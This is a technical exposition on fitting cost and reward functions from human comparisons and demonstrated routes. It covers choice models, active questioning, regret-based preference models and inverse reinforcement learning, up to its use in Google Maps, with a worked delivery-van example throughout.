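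The answers set target probabilities for training the reward. When only one clip was safe, the target probability that the person would choose it was 100 per cent. When both were safe, the target for the better clip was 75 per cent. In the choice formula with β = 1, 75 per cent corresponds to a cost difference of about 1.1, but no finite difference gives 100 per cent. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe driving, while the gap between fast and slow driving stays small.

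Over ten test drives, the resulting car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on ordinary comparisons, but it scored lower than the car trained on comparisons with ties because it slowed down for bends. The method still worked fairly well when the researchers randomly changed 60 per cent of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. Mistakes about safety did more damage, and the car could no longer drive properly once more than 15 per cent of the answers about safety were wrong.

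In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the person chose the most serious hazard from a menu, and the researchers gave each hazard its own target. When the target for grass was slightly higher than the one for potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. When the targets were reversed, it drove onto the grass to avoid potholes. Lowering the target for collisions also made the car hit more potholes, because other cars knocked it into them. Safety was still one weight among others in this system, so a reason like "that clip was unsafe" raised the penalty for unsafe driving but did not rule it out.

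### Setting the weights with sliders

People can also set the weights themselves. Turan, Collins and colleagues describe an interface for this in their roadmap for the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal for AI systems that plan with an explicit model of the world and of what people want. The interface is for public decisions such as how to divide a budget. People first say which features of the decision they care about, and the interface then proposes a way to measure each one. For fairness, it might propose the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

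Next, the software generates a varied set of possible outcomes, including the best one for each feature, and places them on a line from worst to best. The features start with equal weights. The person moves sliders to change the weights, which always add up to 1, and the outcomes immediately move along the line.

With the van's two features, both sliders start at 0.5, which is the same as w = 1, and route C ranks first. It stays first while the minutes slider is between about 0.15 and 0.59. A more varied set of routes would help the driver choose a setting within that range, because the top route could change as she moves the slider.

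Turan and colleagues report no test of the interface. Its main advantage over asking people for a number is that they can see the number's effect. They still have to check that the proposed measure matches what they meant. For example, someone who asks for a fair budget may be thinking of who got a say in it, which the Gini coefficient does not measure.

### Plans people prefer and plans that work

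Comparisons and sliders both rely on people being able to recognize a good plan. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, using an interface called Planorama. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each of 300 questions, a mix of maths problems and trivia questions that required several searches. The 126 participants came from university courses and online forums.

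A participant first saw both plans and picked the one that seemed more likely to help, or called it a tie. The software then assigned one of the two at random and showed it one step at a time, along with a calculator or a search engine. Participants had three minutes to answer. The researchers recorded 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. They combined accuracy and speed into a single measure of how much each plan helped, statistically adjusted for the skill of the people who used it.

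| Way of guessing which plan helped people more | Correct, maths | Correct, trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most participants preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o judged more helpful | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan preferred by each of six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

People's preferences were almost useless as a guide, since guessing at random would be right half the time. The models in the test date from 2024, and newer ones may be more accurate, but that wouldn't change the result for people.

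Some of the disagreement must be noise. With only about seven attempts per plan, the researchers will sometimes have misjudged which plan in a pair was more helpful, and this pulls every figure in the table towards 50 per cent. It is harder to attribute to noise the finding that people who happened to get the plan they had picked were generally no faster or more accurate than people who got the other one. This finding also counts against the idea that people know what suits them even if they disagree with each other.

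Balepur and colleagues looked at all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. In one case, people preferred a plan with a step to find a film director's "biggest box office hit" over one with a step to find his "major films", but searching for the first phrase led several of them to a page about one of his flops. In a maths problem, most people chose a familiar method that gave 30 per cent accuracy over a less familiar one that gave 100 per cent. Participants generally liked short plans, but in maths brevity had no detectable relation to how much a plan helped. Most of the failures the researchers examined came from people making mistakes while carrying out correct steps, and such mistakes are difficult to foresee by reading a plan.

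For the van, this suggests that the dispatcher should measure whatever can be measured, such as by timing the routes instead of asking the driver which looks quickest. But timing can't determine how many minutes a quiet street is worth, so the dispatcher has to ask a person. When the driver compares two routes, the screen should show the minutes and residential kilometres for each, so that her answer reflects what she wants and not how well she predicts traffic.

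Measuring how well a plan works is slower and costs more than asking people which plan they prefer. The Planorama study cost $4,000, even though its questions take only minutes and each have one correct answer. A career plan might take years to assess. The researchers suggest measuring results only for selected cases. They also warn against ignoring preferences altogether, since people may not want to follow a plan they dislike, however well it works.

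### Whose choices, and in which conditions

The driver's choices reveal her own trade-offs, but her data leave out the people along the route who have to put up with the noise. The same person may also want different things as a driver and as a passenger. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues which suggests that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, a cost function that reproduced their driving would be too aggressive for them as passengers.

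Small differences between the people who supply the data can also affect a planner's behaviour. Kazantzidis and colleagues had one person judge most of their clips, then asked a second to repeat the safety questions. The two disagreed on only 2 per cent of the pairs that both answered and that included at least one unsafe clip. But the second person was more relaxed about driving close to the grass, and the car trained on those answers approached the edge of the road slightly more often. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, some because the simulator had garbled the picture and others because the answer was debatable. Skipping debatable pairs gives a model less guidance on the cases people find hard.

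The training conditions matter as much as the people who do the training. In the first DemPref study, several of the robots that learned only from demonstrations put too much weight on avoiding the block. This did no harm in the scene where people had trained them, but when the researchers moved the block closer to the robot, some didn't try to reach the target. The racing car coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both, probably because it had learned to tell the road from the grass by colour.

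More data from the same conditions may not help. If a perfectly consistent driver chose C over A and B on a hundred more mornings, w could still be anywhere between 2/3 and 6. One morning with a different pair of roads raised the lower limit to 1.5. Larian and colleagues apply this idea by first choosing environments that reveal different things about the weights, then choosing what to ask in each. In simulations, this led to better behaviour in new environments than spreading the same number of questions evenly.

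Some situations never appear in ordinary records. A careful driver doesn't hit cyclists, so her trips give the program no collisions to compare with safe driving. The racing study therefore had people drive badly in a simulator. The simulator also had to learn from some examples of bad driving, and for real machines the researchers suggest staging harmless ones, such as rolling a vehicle gently into foam barriers. The van's dispatcher could instead describe a near miss to the driver and ask how long a detour she would take to avoid it.

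## Fitting weights to choices between plans

The choice formula used so far, exp(−β × cost) divided by its sum over all the options, assumes that people make mistakes in a particular way. This assumption lets a program estimate a single value of w from a set of inconsistent choices.

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a driver judges each route by its cost plus a random error, and takes the route with the lowest total. The error might come from overestimating the traffic on one route, or from wanting a change. Economists call this a random utility model. The usual version draws each route's error independently from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with one long tail.

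We can write the cost she perceives for route i as cᵢ − gᵢ/β, where P(gᵢ ≤ x) = exp(−e⁻ˣ). The formula then follows in three steps.

1. The route with the lowest perceived cost also has the lowest value of exp(βcᵢ − gᵢ), because taking the exponential preserves the order.
2. If g has this distribution, e⁻ᵍ has the distribution of the waiting time for a random event. So exp(βcᵢ − gᵢ) behaves like the wait for an event that occurs at the rate exp(−βcᵢ).
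3. When several such events are pending, the chance that a particular one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates:

P(i) = exp(−βcᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−βcⱼ)

The errors have a standard deviation of about 1.28/β minutes, so a higher β means a more reliable driver. The main reason for using the Gumbel distribution is convenience, since normally distributed errors give similar probabilities but no simple formula.

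With only two plans, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c₂ − c₁)))

At β = 1, the driver picks the better of two routes 73 per cent of the time if their costs differ by one minute, and 95 per cent of the time if they differ by three. Researchers have used the same model to score patients in a kidney exchange, based on people's choices between patients.

### Fitting w and β to 100 drivers

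The likelihood of a pair of values for w and β is the probability that they give to all the recorded choices together. Suppose that 100 drivers choose among the three routes, and that 36 take A, 5 take B and 59 take C. The logarithm of the likelihood is

36 ln P(A) + 5 ln P(B) + 59 ln P(C)

Fitting means finding the w and β that make this as large as possible. Here the maximum comes where the predicted shares equal the recorded ones. Dividing one share by another cancels the sum in the formula, which leaves two equations:

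ln(P(A)/P(C)) = β(1 − 1.5w) = ln(36/59) = −0.494

ln(P(B)/P(C)) = β(0.5w − 3) = ln(5/59) = −2.468

Multiplying the second equation by 3 and adding it to the first removes w and leaves −8β = −7.898, so β = 0.99. Putting that into the first equation gives w = 1.0. The drivers' errors have a standard deviation of about 1.3 minutes. The program can estimate β separately only because the weight on minutes is fixed at 1.

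These hundred inconsistent choices put w between about 0.7 and 1.3, with 95 per cent confidence, a much narrower range than a perfectly consistent driver's choices gave. The range is narrower because some drivers took A. Enough did to suggest that A and C are nearly tied, whereas at w = 5 the formula predicts that almost nobody would. But this precision depends on the assumption about errors, which cannot be tested with these data. A model with two unknowns can match almost any split among three routes, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it is right. With more routes, there are more independent shares than unknowns, and a poor fit can show that the model is wrong.

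The same likelihood can also fit other cost formulas. In the 2015 thesis *Learning From Demonstrations in Changing Environments*, an expert compared pairs of paths for a simulated robot that had to remove a tyre or extract an oil filter. Non-linear combinations of the features captured the expert's preferences better than weighted sums did.

### Choosing the next question

Bayesian fitting keeps a probability for every possible w instead of a single best value. After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of each w by the chance that a driver with that w would have given the answer. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

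Suppose the program is given that β is 1 and assigns equal probability to w being 1 or 5. It can choose from three questions, each asking the driver to compare two routes.

| Question | Chance she picks the first if w = 1 | Chance she picks the first if w = 5 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 88% | 0.2% | 0.71 bits |
| A or C? | 38% | 0.2% | 0.21 bits |
| B or C? | 8% | 38% | 0.10 bits |

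The first question is the best. If she picks A, the probability that w is 1 rises from 50 to 99.7 per cent. The last column comes from the formula

expected information = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second is low when the driver herself would be sure of it.

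Volume removal, the older method that often showed people two almost identical movements, uses only the program's uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same plan twice is an optimal question under this method, because both answers are equally likely. It is the worst possible question under the information formula. They also tested an "about equal" button, which the simulated driver presses when the difference in cost is hard to perceive. With their settings, a driver with w = 1 would press it 44 per cent of the time for routes A and C. The button reduced wrong answers under both methods.

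In all four simulated tasks, learning the weights took fewer questions with the information formula than with volume removal. The clearest reported savings, however, came from starting with a demonstration. In a moon-landing game, 10 comparisons after one demonstration did as well as 35 without it. With a robot arm, they did as well as 20. Those comparisons were chosen by volume removal, so the savings are not evidence for the information formula.

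A more accurate w is useful only if it changes the van's route. Both w = 1 and w = 5 select C, so on this map even the best question in the table would make no difference. Wilde (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, chooses questions by their regret, which measures how much worse the van's plan would be if the program used the wrong weight. As a ratio,

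regret = cost of the plan chosen with the wrong weight / cost of the best plan

where the true weight determines both costs. The ratio is 1 for w = 1 and w = 5. If the true w is 8 and the program uses 0.5, the van takes A at a cost of 26 instead of B at 14, a ratio of 1.86. The program therefore looks for plausible weights with high regret and asks the driver to compare the plans they select. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) adds that such plans differ substantially in cost to the user, so people should find them easy to tell apart.

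Wilde reports that this approach substantially outperformed other leading methods. But it needs a realistic set of maps, because a program that calculated regret only on maps where route C is open would never test whether w is 1 or 5.

Wilde also used comparisons to revise rules that users had set for a mobile robot. The users drew roads, slow zones and areas to avoid on a map. The program then showed them a path that obeyed these rules beside one that broke some of them. Nearly all the users accepted some of the rule-breaking paths, and the robot's performance improved substantially. Evidently, many of the rules were stricter than the users wanted once they saw the delay the rules caused.

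### When two options are almost the same

Suppose the map lists a fourth route, C′, which has the same minutes and residential kilometres as C and differs only in passing a roundabout on the other side. The drivers who take C would presumably split between C and C′, so the two routes together would still get about 59 per cent of drivers. The formula predicts that they would get 74 per cent and that the share taking A would fall from 36 to 23 per cent.

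This happens because the ratio of any two shares depends only on the costs of those two routes, so adding C′ must take drivers from A, B and C in equal proportion. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows from assuming that every route has an independent error. That assumption is wrong here because a driver who overestimates the traffic on C will do the same for C′.

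The duplicate also distorts fitting. If 36 drivers take A, 5 take B, and the other 59 split evenly between C and C′, the two equations give w = 0.46 and β = 0.64. The drivers have behaved exactly as before, but the learned w has fallen by more than half. With w = 0.46, the planner sends the van along A.

A map-maker can sometimes spot duplicate roads, but a robot arm can move along a continuous range of paths, almost all of which have near-duplicates. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of two equally good paths, one on each side of an obstacle. The formula gives each a probability of 50 per cent. Adding two more such paths on the right lowers the left path's probability to 25 per cent. The paper's model, LESS, reduces each path's influence according to how many similar paths surround it.

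Economists' usual repair is the nested logit model, which puts similar routes into a group and gives the group a single cost:

group cost = −(λ/β) × ln Σ exp(−β × cost/λ)

The sum runs over the routes in the group, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, grouping has no effect. As λ approaches 0, the group counts as one route with the cost of its lowest-cost member. At λ = 0.2, C and C′ together get 62 per cent. The program can fit λ along with the weights, but someone has to decide which routes to group.

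### When drivers disagree

The 36/5/59 split would also arise without any driver making a mistake if 36 of them had a w below 2/3, 59 had one between 2/3 and 6, and 5 had one above 6.

The two explanations lead to different predictions if route C closes. The single-weight model predicts that 88 per cent of the drivers will take A. If the drivers are consistent but have different weights, each of the 59 who used C will take A only if their own w is below 2, so the total taking A could be anywhere from 36 to 95 per cent.

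A mixed model allows for disagreement by giving each group its own weight:

P(i) = Σ over groups of (the group's share of drivers × P(i) at that group's w)

Economists often use a continuous range of weights instead of separate groups. Mixed models also reduce the problem with duplicates, because the same drivers like both C and C′. If nobody makes mistakes, adding C′ leaves the combined share of C and C′ at 59 per cent.

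Separating error from disagreement requires records of which choices came from the same person. If each driver takes the same route every morning, the variation comes from differences between drivers, but if each takes A on about a third of mornings, the variation is within each driver. Bıyık developed a method that learns several reward functions from one pool of answers and asks people to rank plans. A ranking records several of one person's preferences together, which gives the program more evidence about which answers belong to the same group.

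Even a well-fitted average can serve people badly. Suppose one driver has w = 0 and another has w = 10. With the average, w = 5, the planner sends both along C, at a cost of 11 to the first driver and 16 to the second. With their own weights, the first would take A at a cost of 10, and the second would take B at a cost of 14. A compromise makes sense if they share a van, but if they drive separately, it needlessly makes both worse off.

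### When people judge part of a plan

People often compare short clips of behaviour instead of whole plans. The usual assumption, called the partial-return model, is that they prefer the clip with the lower total cost or higher total reward.

Suppose both clips show two minutes of driving on main roads, starting 10 minutes from the customer. In one the van drives towards the customer, and in the other it drives away. Both clips have a cost of 2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will pick each half the time, but almost everybody would surely prefer the clip in which the van drives towards the customer.

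Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. They also call their measure regret, but it applies to behaviour, whereas Wilde's applies to a mistaken weight. When actions have predictable results,

regret = cost during the clip + lowest possible cost from its end − lowest possible cost from its start

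The first clip has a regret of 2 + 8 − 10 = 0, and the second has 2 + 12 − 10 = 4. At β = 1, people would pick the first 98 per cent of the time. For complete routes between the same two places, the models make the same predictions, because no driving remains at the end. When results depend partly on luck, regret uses the expected cost of each decision, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

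Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a simple delivery game. A van moved around a grid of 100 squares, earning $50 for reaching its destination and losing $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface, and some squares had coins or roadblocks. People recruited online learned these amounts, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

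Each model's score is its average prediction loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual answer. Guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62, and regret scored 0.57. Regret typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 57 per cent, against 54 for partial return and 50 for guessing, so neither model predicted individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, which is direct evidence that they consider more than the accumulated cost.

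Regret also helped most when data were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without them, that model produced driving worse than random moves.

Using regret takes more computation because the program must find the best plan from both the start and the end of each clip for every weight it considers. This may be why partial return remains common. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) calls both models mainstream, and *SP3O* (2026) proposes one between them.

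*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return. The program learns a score for how good each decision is and uses it as a reward. A planner that maximizes this score can still behave optimally in the setting where people gave their answers, but whether a turn is a good decision depends on the map. After roadworks, a score that favours turning left at the church may be wrong, even though the driver's trade-off between minutes and houses hasn't changed.

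### Changing how people answer

If people's answers don't fit the model, it may be possible to change how they answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their answers significantly towards the preference model based on that number. This is impossible in practice, because calculating the numbers requires already knowing the reward.

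Teaching people to calculate one of the two measures also made their answers follow that measure more closely, with 10 people in each group. In a new game with a spaceship, people trained on partial return still followed it more closely than untrained people did, but training on regret had no such effect. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's answers were already closer to regret than the answers of those trained on partial return were to partial return.

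Rewording the question takes much less effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret. In a version with tunnels that led to random places, another wording produced a significant shift towards regret, although the researchers had intended it to encourage a different model. Each group had only 9 or 10 people, so these results don't establish which wording is best, but they are a reason to test a question's wording before using it.

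The regret model assumes that people imagine the best possible continuation of a clip. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, point out that people may instead imagine what this particular machine would do next. For example, a short road along a cliff edge is a good choice for an expert driver, but someone who imagines a clumsy robot driving it would judge it a terrible one.

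One group of people watched a video of a simulated car driving well, and another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. The people who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the third. Each group had 46 people, and the analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence.

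In a simulated grid with a cliff, the robot usually behaved worse when the simulated judge had wrong beliefs about it. A robot that moved at random half the time scored −7.4 when the judge knew this and −8.5 when the judge assumed it never moved at random. But when the robot moved at random a tenth of the time, the result was better if the judge assumed it never did than if the judge knew the truth. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people a representative sample of the machine's current behaviour before asking for comparisons, because a flattering selection would manipulate their answers.

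*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also uses regret, to train language models on pairs of answers. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the larger of the two main models won 60.1 per cent of its comparisons after training with regret. It won 44.5 per cent after training with DPO, a common method that doesn't use regret, and 63.9 per cent with KTO, which is based on a psychological theory of gains and losses. The training pairs were synthetic or labelled by whether a maths solution was correct, so the experiment shows that regret can be useful in training but does not test how people judge.

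Comparing whole plans avoids much of the difficulty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this, partly because partial-return labels do not match human judgements. But a long plan contains many decisions, and one answer does not show which of them the person liked. The van's routes are short and differ in only two features, so the dispatcher can show the driver complete routes.

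## Fitting a cost function to demonstrated plans

When a driver drives to the customer, the record contains only the route she took, whereas a comparison between two routes also records the one she rejected. The van's map has three routes, but real maps have far more. On a street grid, there are 184,756 routes to a point ten blocks east and ten blocks north, even if the driver only ever heads east or north. For twenty blocks each way, there are about 138 billion, and if she may also drive in circles, the number is infinite.

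The choice formula in the last section divides by a sum over all the options, which is a problem when there are too many to list. One remedy is to list a few good routes and treat the trip as a choice among those. Google Maps could already suggest about five routes for each trip, but *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* rejects this remedy because people had often driven a route that was not among the five. The methods below either use a planner to find the alternatives that matter most, or add up all the alternatives without listing them.

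### Making the demonstration win by a margin

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) requires the demonstration to cost less than each alternative by a margin, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. The margin could be, for example, the number of places that the alternative visits and the demonstration does not. If the demonstration only had to cost no more than any alternative, setting every weight to zero would meet the requirement, because all plans would tie.

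The program only has to check the alternative that comes closest to breaking this rule. An ordinary planner can find it once the program has taken the margin off the cost of each place the driver avoided. The loss, which the program tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = cost of the demonstration − lowest value, over all plans, of (cost − margin)

It is zero when the demonstration beats every alternative by the full margin. Otherwise the program changes the weight and runs the planner again:

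new w = w + step size × (residential km in the planner's plan − residential km in the demonstration)

Suppose the driver took route C, and A and B each have a margin of two minutes. With a step size of 1, the program reaches an answer in four steps. (The full method also penalizes large weights, which this example leaves out.)

| w | A minus margin | B minus margin | C | Planner picks | Change in w |
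|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 | 11 | A | +1.5 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 12 | 11.75 | A | +1.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | 12.5 | B | −0.5 |
| 2.5 | 13 | 12 | 12.25 | B | −0.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Tie | None |

At w = 2, route C has a cost of 12 and the other two routes each have a cost of 14. C's advantage is less than two minutes at every other weight, although any w between 2/3 and 6 is consistent with the trip.

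Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on route planning for outdoor robots. After training on one example path on a satellite image, the program planned a route along the road in a region it had not seen, and after training on a different example, it planned a route hidden among the trees. They also tried a program that learned only which way to move next, which typically predicted 70 to 85 per cent of the moves correctly. It still produced poor paths, because a path contains many moves and a few bad ones can spoil it. They also had a trainer label areas of the map as having low, medium or high cost. The resulting cost map looked right, but the planner's paths were significantly worse than those from margin planning.

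Margin planning has trouble with inconsistent people. Of the hundred drivers in the last section, 36 took A, 5 took B and 59 took C, and the choice formula gave w = 1.0. Margin planning gives w = 2 if the margin is two minutes and 1.33 if it is one minute, so the weight depends on the margin the designer picked. It also gives no probabilities, and at either weight it just predicts C.

### Matching the average features

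Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) made this objection in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and instead required the model's predicted routes to have, on average, the same features as the routes people drove. Many sets of probabilities for the routes would satisfy this requirement. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the requirement allows and so adds no preference beyond what is needed to match the data. This gives the familiar choice formula, with every possible route as an option.

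To fit w, the program needs to know whether a higher value would make the recorded trips more or less probable. The slope of the log-likelihood, per trip, is

slope = β × (residential km the model expects − residential km the drivers averaged)

For the same hundred drivers, fitting starts from w = 0 with β = 1. The costs of A, B and C are then 10, 14 and 11, so their probabilities under the model are 72.1, 1.3 and 26.5 per cent. The expected distance on residential streets is therefore 0.721 × 2 + 0.265 × 0.5 = 1.58 km per trip, whereas the drivers averaged 0.36 × 2 + 0.59 × 0.5 = 1.02 km. The model's figure is too high, so w must rise.

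With a step size of 1, w goes up by the difference, to 0.56. The model's average is now 1.27 km, which is still too high, so the next two steps raise w to 0.82 and 0.92. w converges to 1.0, where the two averages are equal. If the cost is a weighted sum and each turn leads to a known place, the log-likelihood has no lower peaks where the program could get stuck.

This step closely resembles the one in margin planning. Both compare the demonstration with what the current weights predict, but margin planning uses a single route, while maximum entropy uses an average over all routes.

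Matching the drivers' average minutes and residential kilometres also guarantees that the model's average cost equals theirs, whatever their true w is. Abbeel and Ng had proved this for their own method in 2004. The guarantee holds only for a model that picks routes at random in the learned proportions, whereas a navigation system picks the lowest-cost route every time. At w = 1 it always takes C, with 11 minutes and 0.5 km, while the drivers averaged 10.8 minutes and 1.02 km. If the drivers' true w is 1, the planner's cost is lower than theirs, at 11.5 against 11.8. If they don't mind houses at all, its cost is slightly higher, at 11 against 10.8.

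### Adding up routes without listing them

The program still has to find the expected kilometres on a map with billions of routes. It can do so because routes share streets. Let Z at a junction be the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all routes from that junction to the customer. At the customer's door Z is 1, and everywhere else

Z at a junction = sum, over the streets leaving it, of exp(−β × street's cost) × Z at the street's far end

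The program works backwards from the customer, calculating a term for each street. On the ten-by-ten grid, this takes 220 multiplications, one per street, instead of a calculation for each of 184,756 routes. The probability that a driver at a junction takes a particular street is that street's term divided by the sum of the terms for all the streets the driver could take from there. The program then works forwards from the depot, starting with a probability of 1 and dividing it at each junction in these proportions. This gives the expected traffic on each street. Multiplying each street's expected traffic by its residential kilometres and adding the results gives the expected total of residential kilometres.

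If routes can contain loops, the program has to repeat the backward pass until the numbers stop changing, which may never happen. Suppose every junction offers three ways onward. Each extra street triples the number of routes but multiplies their probability by exp(−β × street's cost). At β = 1, the sum over routes grows without limit if the average street costs less than about 1.1 minutes, as many city streets do. The Google Maps researchers proved the general condition for this failure and saw it during training, as sudden jumps in the loss when street costs became too low. They controlled it by choosing starting values and step sizes carefully. Ziebart and colleagues had considered only reasonably good routes, which limited the looping.

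The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and the cost function used 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The researchers fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

| Method | Trips where the predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance |
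|---|---|
| Fastest route | 43.1% |
| Margin planning | 46.6% |
| Choices street by street (below) | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 53.0% |

The differences between maximum entropy and the other methods were statistically significant, but any method that allowed for imperfect drivers gave most of the improvement over the fastest route.

### One junction at a time

The street-by-street model in the table comes from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated a demonstration as a series of separate choices. At each junction, the probability that the driver takes a street is proportional to

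exp(−β × (street's cost + lowest cost from its far end to the customer))

She may therefore choose badly at this junction, but the model assumes she will take the best route afterwards. The probability of the trip is the product of the probabilities of all her choices. The program uses this to update the prior, which is the probability it assigned to each cost function before receiving the data.

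The van's three routes separate at the depot, so a trip involves only one choice. Suppose the program initially considers w = 0, 1 and 10 equally probable. The probability of a trip along C is 27 per cent if w = 0, 59 per cent if w = 1 and 12 per cent if w = 10. After seeing one such trip, the program assigns the three values probabilities of 27, 61 and 12 per cent.

The prior can also include what the designer already knows. For instance, if most places on a map probably carry no reward or penalty, the prior can favour values near zero. Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring situations in an adventure game, since these tend to be worth similar amounts.

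With many unknown values, the program can't try every combination, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through the possible reward functions. At each step it proposes a small change and checks whether the current best plan is still the best under the new function, replanning only if it isn't. It always accepts a change that makes the reward function more probable, and accepts one that makes it half as probable half the time. Over a long walk, the time spent near each reward function is proportional to its probability.

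The planner needs one cost function, and Ramachandran and Amir proved that using the average minimizes the expected loss. If one driver's w is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the average is 5 and the planner picks route C, which has an expected cost of 13.5, compared with 14 for B and 20 for A. Averaging makes sense here because the planner has to pick a single route, which it didn't for the last section's two drivers.

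Ziebart and colleagues objected to modelling drivers' choices one junction at a time. In their example, three routes are equally good and two of them share their first street. A model of whole routes gives each a probability of one third. The street-by-street model splits drivers equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. Its proportions can change on the return journey, although the roads are just as good.

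But this isn't always a fault. Route C′ in the last section differed from C only in passing a roundabout on the other side, and the formula for whole routes wrongly gave the pair 74 per cent of the drivers. If the two share every street up to the roundabout, the street-by-street model gives the pair the correct 59 per cent. Which model is better depends on whether drivers see routes that start together as real alternatives.

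### All three methods in Google Maps

The Google Maps study, published in 2024, combines the three methods. In its model, a driver can make imperfect choices for the next H streets and then follows the lowest-cost route to the destination.

At H = 0 the driver always takes the lowest-cost route, so each training step compares the recorded trip with the planner's route. This is margin planning, with the margins included in the street costs. At H = 1 she chooses imperfectly at one junction and drives perfectly afterwards, as Ramachandran and Amir assumed. If H is infinite, she considers every possible route, as in the maximum entropy method. Training is faster when H is low because the planner finds most of the route, and it slows as H rises because the program has to repeat the backward pass.

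The researchers tried horizons of 2, 10 and 100. A horizon of 10 produced the most accurate routes, and training was 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy. They suggest that drivers may plan similarly, weighing all the nearby options and approximating the rest of the trip. The routes' accuracy is only weak evidence for this, since it differed little between horizons.

The road network had about 200 million states, roughly one for each junction. Two weeks of trips by Google Maps navigation users provided 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and contained about 100 road segments. To make the problem manageable, the researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate cost function for each. They also merged junctions that had only one way out and split up the busiest ones. These two changes together made training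 2.7 times faster. Training the final model still took 1.4 GPU-years, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 1.4 years.

Using a fitted cost function takes much less computation than fitting it. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that Google can calculate the cost of every road segment once, store the results and run a fast search for each request. With a model that copies drivers' behaviour instead, Google would have to compute a decision at every junction of every requested route.

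The main measure was how often the suggested route exactly matched the driven one. The baseline was Google's existing formula, which added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the travel time. For cars, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent worldwide, a relative increase of 15.9 per cent. For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, they rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent, a relative increase of 24.1 per cent. Barnes calls both improvements global, but the two-wheeler figure comes from nine cities because worldwide data were not available.

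An exact match is a strict test, since one different street counts as a failure. The overlap between the suggested and driven routes, a more forgiving measure, rose only from 69 to 72 per cent for cars worldwide. The trips also came from people using Google's directions at the time. Some presumably took a route because Google had suggested it, which would favour the old formula in both comparisons.

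### The cost function mattered more than the algorithm

Before training the worldwide model, the researchers tested each algorithm with four kinds of cost function in the nine cities. These are the exact-match rates for cars:

| Algorithm | Weighted sum | Neural network | Parameter for each street | Network plus street parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin planning (H = 0) | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
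| Bayesian (H = 1) | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy (H infinite) | 45.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| Adjustable H | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

The engineers' hand-tuned penalty formula scored 42.7 per cent in these cities, and the fastest route scored 40.3 per cent. Margin planning with a weighted sum therefore did no better than the hand-tuned formula. The researchers also found margin planning unstable to train, and suspect that it works poorly when drivers are inconsistent.

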